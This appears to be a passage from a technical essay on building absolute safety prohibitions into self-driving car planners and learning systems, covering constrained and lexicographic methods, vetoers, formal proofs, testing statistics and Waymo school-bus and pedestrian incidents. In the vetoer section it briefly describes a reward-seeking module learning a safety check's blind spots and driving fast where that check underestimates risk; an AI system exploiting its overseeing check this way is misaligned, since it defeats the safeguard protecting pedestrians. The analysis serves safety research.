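*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this update to learn from recorded data, so the program doesn't have to try dangerous actions. The program first learns to reduce cost, then trains the same network to increase reward while λ penalises cost. *LexiSafe* describes safety as a non-negotiable priority and reports fewer violations than earlier constrained methods. But it counts a policy as feasible if its expected cost is within the budget, which still permits the one fast pass in nine. It also relies on the network to keep what it learned about safety while it learns to earn more reward.

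The direct remedy is to set μ(s, a) to zero for every action whose own risk exceeds the limit. The programme stays linear, and the car drives at 30 km/h every time. As with a chance constraint, the risk must cover the whole pass rather than one planning step.

### Ethically compliant planning

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) offers both kinds of limit. The MDP describes only the task, and a separate moral principle adds constraints to the linear programme. One version, based on divine command theory, lists forbidden states and sets μ(s, a) to zero for every action that could lead to one. Another treats the rules as duties that can conflict and limits the expected total penalty for neglecting them.

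They tested these on a simulated car that could drive through a city at the speed limit, 10 mph above it or 10 mph below it. When they forbade speeding everywhere, and also forbade driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic, the car complied on every road. Its policy was worth between 21 and 28 per cent less than the best unrestricted policy. Under the loosest limit on expected penalties, the loss was between 7 and 19 per cent, but on the first road of one route, in light pedestrian traffic, the car chose at random between driving at the limit and speeding. This is an example of the averaging trap, although the designers meant this version to allow some neglect of duty.

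The list of forbidden states works because the car controls its own speed. If collisions were on the list, no policy would satisfy the rule, and Svegliato and colleagues would call the system unrealizable. A programmer who wants zero probability of a violation must therefore forbid something the car controls, such as exceeding the safe speed beside a row of vans.

They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to implement a set of driving rules twice, once by changing the rewards and once by using the separate moral principle. With the separate principle, every expert produced an optimal policy that met the rules, in 24 minutes on average. Changing the rewards took 45 minutes on average, and most of the resulting policies broke the rules or were needlessly slow. The sample was small, and the rules allowed one violation "in expectation", which is exactly what the framework measures.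 But the result supports keeping the prohibition out of the reward, where its effect depends on all the other reward values.

### Learning several aims in order

Lexicographic learning ranks rewards by importance and sets no budget for violations. In the basic method from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the program keeps a separate Q estimate for each reward. In each state it finds the actions whose estimate for the most important reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among them by the next reward. Because τ is measured from the best estimate, the programmer doesn't need to know in advance what level of safety the car can reach.

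The tolerance is necessary because two learned estimates almost never tie. To prove that the program finds the exact lexicographic optimum, Skalse and colleagues assume that τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. Nobody generally knows that difference beforehand. With a larger τ, the eventual loss on the top reward can reach τ/(1 − γ). If τ is a risk of 1 in a million and γ is 0.99, this maximum loss is 1 in 10,000, which equals the whole risk of passing the vans at 50 km/h.

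The proof also requires bounded rewards, which excludes infinite penalties, and requires the program to try every action in every state infinitely often. For a car, this training has to take place in a simulator, because some of those actions would hit people.

Skalse and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated intersection with dense traffic. Each collision had a cost of 1, and reaching the destination earned a reward of 10. None of the programs learned to collide much less often than a car acting at random, but they did learn to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a bad way to fail under an absolute prohibition, because a car that cannot learn to avoid collisions should not go on to learn to reach its destination.

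In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn that strict priority can also make a learned policy keep the car still to gain a negligible amount of clearance. They rank safety above risk reduction, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and estimate the whole distribution of future rewards for each aim, not just the average. Two actions count as equal on an aim if the scores of their distributions differ by no more than a set tolerance. They tested the method in a driving simulator, at three junctions that were not used in training and had no traffic signals. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision under the stricter of the two tolerances they tried.

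| Traffic density | One weighted reward | Ranking used only to choose actions | Ranking also used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 27.7% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 33.5% | 35.3% |

The ranking clearly helps, but a car that puts safety first still crashes in about a third of its runs in dense traffic. This is because the ranking only selects the action with the best estimate, and the estimate may be wrong or every action may be dangerous. Abouelazm and colleagues call the version in the last column their best, citing its success rate, although it collided slightly more often than the version beside it. The two versions differ by at most four percentage points, which is close to the variation between runs. These rates come from research programs at deliberately difficult junctions, so they can't be used to estimate how often cars crash on public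 roads.

### What the Ethical Decision Head leaves of the prohibition

The simulated car of Mbrice and colleagues, which can lose 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian, makes only one decision per scenario. It avoids the problems of long plans but illustrates how a prohibition can get lost in a reward. Its total reward is

0.3 · base reward + 0.7 · learned reward + λ · explicit ethical reward.

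The base reward covers basic safety, and the learned reward comes from a model of two human raters' preferences. The switch λ, which is normally off, turns on the 100-point deduction.

The reported Kantian result uses a different rule, under which holding course is correct in all 200 scenarios, so a program that ignored its input would get every answer right. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a check that their training works, not as evidence of ethical learning. The two rules also conflict, since the deduction would allow a swerve into an empty lane.

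If somebody turns the switch on, the deduction easily outweighs the learned reward, which can add or subtract at most 2.1 points because the program limits it to between −3 and 3 before weighting it. A larger deduction would not make the rule more absolute, because before each update the training method calculates how much better or worse each action did than expected and divides these figures by their spread. If a tenth of a batch incurs the 100-point deduction, the spread is about 30 points, and a one-point difference between two permitted actions shrinks to about 0.03. A deduction of 1,000 points would shrink it to about 0.003 and leave the signal against swerving about the same.

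The raters' feedback can also make the car depart from the rule its designers intended. When Mbrice and colleagues trained a utilitarian version to minimise casualties, it chose the prescribed action in up to 90.3 per cent of test scenarios without the feedback, but in 42.5 per cent with it. The raters often favoured self-sacrifice over saving the most people. Two raters cannot represent the public, but the result is a good reason not to let an absolute rule depend on learned preferences.

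The same network already contains something much closer to a prohibition. Its designers subtract a billion from the scores for braking and accelerating before converting the scores to probabilities. This makes the chance of either action practically zero, whatever the rewards, and leaves only holding course and swerving. The network also receives the number of pedestrians in each direction, so its designers could block any swerve towards a pedestrian in the same way. No rater's preference could outweigh such a constraint on the car's actions.

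### Rewarding acts instead of outcomes

Barrington argues that an absolutist agent cannot be described as maximising expected value. In his example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, knowing that exactly one chamber is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, and his rule permits a 1 per cent risk of killing.

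Ronnie shouldn't pull the trigger if he knows that the first chamber is loaded, because his duty forbids it, or if he knows that it is empty, because he would then have no reason to frighten Amber. But when he doesn't know, the risk is small enough to ignore, and the chance of saving many people makes pulling the trigger right. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if an act is right whether or not something is true, it is also right when one doesn't know. Anyone who maximises expected value obeys the principle, because the expected value of an act is the average of its values in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

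The violation comes from the permitted risk, not from the priority of the duty. If Ronnie counted every risk of killing, he would never pull the trigger, and the conflict would disappear. Oddly, the permitted risk also gives him a reason not to look inside the revolver, because after looking he would refuse to pull the trigger whatever he saw. For a car that plans over many steps, slowing down to look is itself an action, so a programmer should check that a permitted risk never leads the car to avoid looking.

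Barrington concludes that the designer should reward the agent for acting as it should, rather than for producing good outcomes. Suppose a painkiller could cure a patient's headache but has a 50 per cent chance of killing them. An ordinary learning program that prescribes the drug loses reward only if the patient dies, whereas Barrington's would lose reward for prescribing it even if it works.

For the vans, this means penalising every pass at 50 km/h, including the 9,999 in 10,000 that hit nobody. The program then learns from its first pass instead of waiting for a strike. A penalty equivalent to more than 4.8 seconds of delay makes 30 km/h the better choice, whereas a penalty for strikes has to exceed 53,000 seconds. But the penalty is still finite, so a passenger's greater hurry could outweigh it, and Barrington notes that the system must learn the probabilities before anyone can train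 it to recognise risk.

### Checks after a learned planner

In Barrington's other design, one module learns to maximise reward, but it can act only through a second module, the vetoer, which blocks any act with an unacceptable risk. On the street, if the first module selects 50 km/h, the vetoer blocks it, and the first module has to select a slower speed. Since the vetoer checks each pass separately, the car cannot offset one fast pass by taking less risk on the other eight. The veto also protects people while the car is still exploring, and it remains in place if the simulator used for training differed from the real street.

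Research systems already divide the work between learned and conventional software. In Abouelazm and colleagues' car, the learned network chooses only a target speed and a sideways position in the lane, and a conventional planner turns these into a trajectory that fits the road. This limits the shape of the car's path but does not enforce the ban on collisions. A programmer could enforce it by adding a check between the planner and the controls, as with the safety filters described earlier.

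How far ahead the check looks matters as much as where it is placed. Svegliato and colleagues criticise "ethical governors", which permit or prohibit each action in turn, for considering only the immediate reaction. Such a governor could approve a turn into a narrow street where every later action breaks the rule. A filter that accepts an action only if the car can still stop safely afterwards covers the next few seconds, but choosing a route still requires planning further ahead. The check also needs a fail-safe manoeuvre for when it rejects everything the planner proposes.

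Barrington expects the first module to learn which acts the vetoer will refuse and to stop valuing them. That makes refusals rarer, but the module can learn the vetoer's mistakes the same way. If the vetoer underestimates the risk beside tall vans, a module rewarded for speed will learn to drive fast there.

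## Testing whether the prohibition holds

Even a vetoer can be wrong, so a regulator or buyer judging the car needs evidence that it follows the rule on the street. When it breaks the rule, they also need a way to find out which part failed.

### What to record

At every planning step, the car should log whether it broke the rule, how much slack its plan used, whether the solver found a permitted plan, and whether the emergency manoeuvre took over. Testers should also count needless stops, because a car could score perfectly on the other measures by never moving.

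| Record | Likely faults |
|---|---|
| A violation that the plan did not contain | Perception or prediction was wrong, or the inequality does not match the rule |
| Slack in the plan although a permitted plan existed | The weights are too low, the penalty is squared, or the solver stopped early |
| No permitted plan | The rules are too strict or conflict, an earlier prediction was wrong, or the solver missed a solution |
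| Emergency manoeuvre on a calm street | The solver is too slow or unreliable |
| Needless stop | The wording is too broad, the prediction is too cautious, or the car detected something that was not there |

Most rows list several faults. To tell them apart, testers can replay the recorded moment and change one component at a time. If the violation disappears when the planner gets everyone's true position, perception was at fault. Giving the planner the movements people actually made tests the prediction, and giving the solver unlimited time tests the solver. Running a cascade instead, which has no weights, shows whether the weights were at fault. If the violation remains after each of these changes, the wording of the prohibition is probably at fault. The method is imperfect because people in a recording cannot react when the car does something new.

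Hajieghrary and colleagues made two such changes to Torc's four-tier controller. In 40 scenarios, they cut the solver's time limit from 120 to 30 milliseconds. The share of unfinished plans rose from 12 to 55 per cent, but average compliance with the safety and traffic rules was still only 0.14 percentage points below that of a replay of the human driver. In 30 scenarios, they also replaced the predicted velocities with the actual future velocities from the recording, and average compliance did not change. Slow solving and poor velocity estimates therefore seem to have little effect on average compliance, though they could still affect compliance with a single rule.

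The same controller's collision constraint does not match the rule used to score it. The constraint keeps the centre of the car 3 m from the centre of a pedestrian, while the scoring program requires 62.5 cm between their nearest points. A pedestrian 3 m ahead of the centre of a 5 m car is 50 cm from the bumper, so the planner would record no slack but the scoring program would record a violation. Testers should therefore not score a car with the planner's inequality.

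Each rule needs its own slack log, because a slack variable shared by several rules shows only the worst violation. Hajieghrary and colleagues divided each rule's violation by its threshold to compare the rules. The controller relaxed its collision rule on 2.5 per cent of steps, the road edge on 4.9 per cent, the speed limit on 1.6 per cent and the route on about 17 per cent. Anyone judging an absolute prohibition should first check how often, within that 2.5 per cent, a plan with no collision slack was available.

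Needless stops are hard to count. One of the scoring rules records a violation whenever the car averages less than 0.5 m/s over two seconds, after the first five seconds. The human drivers complied only 65 per cent of the time, presumably because the rule makes no exception for red lights and queues. Hajieghrary and colleagues also suggest measuring progress as distance driven divided by route length, which gave 0.93 for the human replay, 0.91 for the controller and almost zero for a car that did nothing. This measure identifies a car that hardly moves, but a tester still has to look for the reason for each stop.

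### Proofs and their assumptions

A mathematical proof covers every case its model allows, which no number of test drives can do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) as a model for such proofs. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

The RSS rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

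d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to B. During its response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

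If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 13.6 m. Rain that reduces the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² raises the minimum to 22.8 m. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car needs 25.7 m. A car that keeps only 13.6 m in either situation can crash despite a valid proof, because the proof's assumptions no longer hold.

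*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that RSS prevents collisions in the lengthwise direction. The proof does not cover a child who runs in from the side. The paper also turns the model into Python code whose safety follows from the proof, and adds monitors that measure how well a simulated car agrees with the model. Testers need these monitors most, because they show when the proof no longer applies.

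RSS also guarantees less than an absolute prohibition requires. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the rules as obligations and permissions, explains that they would lead to zero accidents if all cars in traffic followed them. When others drive recklessly, the guarantee covers only blame. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states as a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be held responsible for an accident. Proving this takes some care, because delays can lead two cars to identify different moments from which to assign blame.

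A proof that a car will never be to blame for a collision fits a rule against initiating collisions, but it doesn't show that the car obeys "never endanger a child", because a blameless car can still hit a child who runs into the road. A regulator should therefore compare the proved statement with the prohibition word for word before accepting a proof.

Online verification constructs the proof while the car is driving. Like the predictive safety filter, the program accepts only plans that end in a safe stop. If a new plan fails the check, the car carries out the last stop that passed. The planned path must also avoid every road user's reachable set, which is all the positions that person or vehicle could occupy at each moment under assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The program checks the situation the car is in, so nobody has to foresee it.

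The proof holds only if the car detects everyone, people stay within the assumed limits, and the car follows its plan accurately enough. The program computes no reachable set for a child hidden behind a van unless it places an imaginary child there. Testers can easily check the assumed limits against recordings. If the program assumed that a child could run at no more than 3 m/s, and a recording shows the child 3.5 m from where they were a second earlier, the proof did not cover that second. Testers should count these cases even when nobody came close to harm, because they are much more common than collisions.

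### What an average hides in simulation

A simulation can include sensor errors, odd road layouts and slow computers that a proof leaves out, but it covers only the scenarios someone chose. The results also depend on how testers combine them. In the 150 scenarios described earlier, the Torc controller nearly matched the human replay on average, but not on every individual rule.

| Rule | Human replay | Controller | Difference in points |
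|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 62.5 cm from pedestrians and cyclists | 98.90% | 99.10% | +0.20 |
| Yield to people on a crosswalk | 93.48% | 93.89% | +0.41 |
| Do not cross the road edge | 99.98% | 97.12% | −2.85 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% | −2.25 |
| Stay on the drivable surface | 100.00% | 97.94% | −2.06 |
| Keep out of bike lanes | 99.04% | 98.08% | −0.96 |
| Keep a safe following distance | 85.93% | 88.53% | +2.59 |
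| Leave enough room at the side | 54.99% | 56.85% | +1.85 |

Better following distances cancelled out driving over the edge of the road, even though the controller's ranking puts the road edge in the top tier and following distance in the bottom one. Nobody who regards the road edge as a safety rule would accept that exchange. Some of the gains in following distance may also not be real. Hajieghrary and colleagues point out that a replayed human driver cannot react to the simulated traffic, which may make the human's following distances look worse than they were.

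The losses were also concentrated in particular scenarios. On the three rules with the largest losses, the controller did 4.8 points worse than the human in the half of the scenarios where their paths differed most, and the loss was zero in the other half. An overall average alone hides both facts, so a tester should ask for results by rule and by scenario.

Percentages can mislead even for a single rule, because these scores give the share of all planning steps without a violation, including steps where the rule was irrelevant. Suppose a scenario has 187 steps, a pedestrian is on the crosswalk during 10 of them, and the car fails to yield in 5. The score is 97.3 per cent, although the car broke the rule in half the steps where it applied. This helps to explain how the Torc controller, which has no term for yielding at crosswalks, could still match the human's score on that rule.

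For an absolute prohibition, the number of violations matters more than the percentage. The 150 scenarios contain about 47 minutes of driving, so 99.1 per cent compliance means the car spent roughly 25 seconds within 62.5 cm of a pedestrian or cyclist. In the human replay, it spent about 31 seconds that close, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The violations weren't necessarily collisions, but a tester should examine each one.

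To test the rule about hidden children, testers also have to write scenarios that include them. They can vary the gap beside the vans, the child's running speed and the moment the child appears, and record the impact speed in each run. A car that obeys the speed limit derived earlier should hit nobody within the assumed range of gaps and speeds. Runs outside that range show how badly the car fails when a child is faster than the programmer assumed.

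### How many passes without a strike

Road driving includes everything that a simulation leaves out, but strikes are so rare that even a spotless record proves little. Suppose a car has probability p of striking a child on each pass, and the passes are independent. The probability of n passes without a strike is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is no more than 1 in 50,000, testers need a spotless record long enough that a car at the limit would have achieved it at most 5 per cent of the time:

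(1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

This gives n of about 150,000 passes, which can be estimated by tripling the 50,000 in the limit. If the car hits one child during the test, it needs about 237,000 passes instead.

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass ten rows of vans a day could finish 150,000 passes in 15 days. If their risk were just at the permitted limit, they would be expected to hit three children in that time. The same fleet driving past at 30 km/h, with half the permitted risk, would still have a 78 per cent chance of hitting at least one child and failing the test. Road driving should therefore be used only to confirm that a car is safe enough, after proofs and simulations have already made this likely.

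The passes are also never fully independent. A thousand cars with the same software can all fail when the sun is low, and 150,000 passes down an empty street at night provide no evidence of how the car will drive during the morning school run. The count must restart after any software update that changes the car's driving.

Counting near misses gives results sooner than counting collisions. If a car should stay 1.5 m from pedestrians, testers can count how often it comes closer, which may take hundreds of passes instead of hundreds of thousands. Converting that count into a risk of collision requires an assumption about how often a small error becomes a large one. The same difficulty caused the safety margin to range from 82 cm to 45 m.

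Published crash counts are a poor substitute because they grow with the fleet. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 69 reported crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 involving cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. There were 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. More than 80 per cent of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo car was standing still. Without the distance driven and the kinds of street, readers can learn almost nothing from these figures about the risk to a child.

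### School buses that Waymo cars passed

The American rule on school buses is a good test of an absolute prohibition. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. A stopped car can always obey by not moving, so a violation can rarely be excused on the grounds that every action broke a rule.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

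In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. According to its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The software then classified some cars that were yielding to a bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions, and said it had updated every car by 17 November.

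If this account is right, a change to prediction exposed a mistake in priorities that had done no visible harm until then. Testers should therefore repeat every test of a prohibition after any update, even one to another part of the program. The filing doesn't show how the planner encodes the school-bus rule, so a low weight, a wrong ranking, or a hard constraint that switched off too early could have produced this behaviour.

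The violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January, including some after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would.

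One of the later cases had a different cause, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes. In a count of violations, this case would look the same as the ones in the recall, even though no change of weights or constraints would have corrected the assistant's answer.

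*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The recall filing mentions that the company's safety board considered how often people pass buses illegally, but gives no figures. Even a favourable comparison would not show whether the cars obey an absolute rule, which requires that a car never drive past a stopped bus when it could have stayed put.

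In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

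A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations. According to Waymo's own chronology, the first known incident of this kind led to no citation. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so they may have met around 50,000 during the school weeks since March. If they had passed none of those buses illegally, that would support an upper limit of about 1 illegal pass per 17,000 encounters. For anyone to check this, Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters and all the violations, however they were discovered.

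### The collision near a Santa Monica school

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* says that federal records contained one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child.

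The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 m earlier. A car leaving that zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within a few metres by accelerating gently, so the known speed does not show that the vehicle broke the lower limit.

The collision also doesn't show how the car encodes its rules. The car could have driven this way with a finite penalty for strikes, a hard constraint based on slower children, or an infinite penalty and a planner that assigned a strike zero probability. Under the earlier assumptions of a half-second reaction, braking at 8 m/s² and a child running at 3 m/s, a car at 17 mph needs 2.9 m between the queue and its path. Since the car hit the girl, at least one of these figures must have been wrong for that street. To tell which, an investigator would need the gap, her speed and the car's reaction time, and the preliminary account gives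 none of them.

Waymo claims that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both claims are right, the car had about an eighth of its original kinetic energy when it hit her, while with a human driver it would have had about two-thirds. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no speed at impact.

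Even if the figures are correct, the comparison starts with both drivers doing 17 mph. It covers reaction and braking, but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. A car at 10 mph might have stopped before reaching the child. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the regulator's inquiry into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The notice makes no finding, and NTSB's preliminary account does not determine the probable cause.
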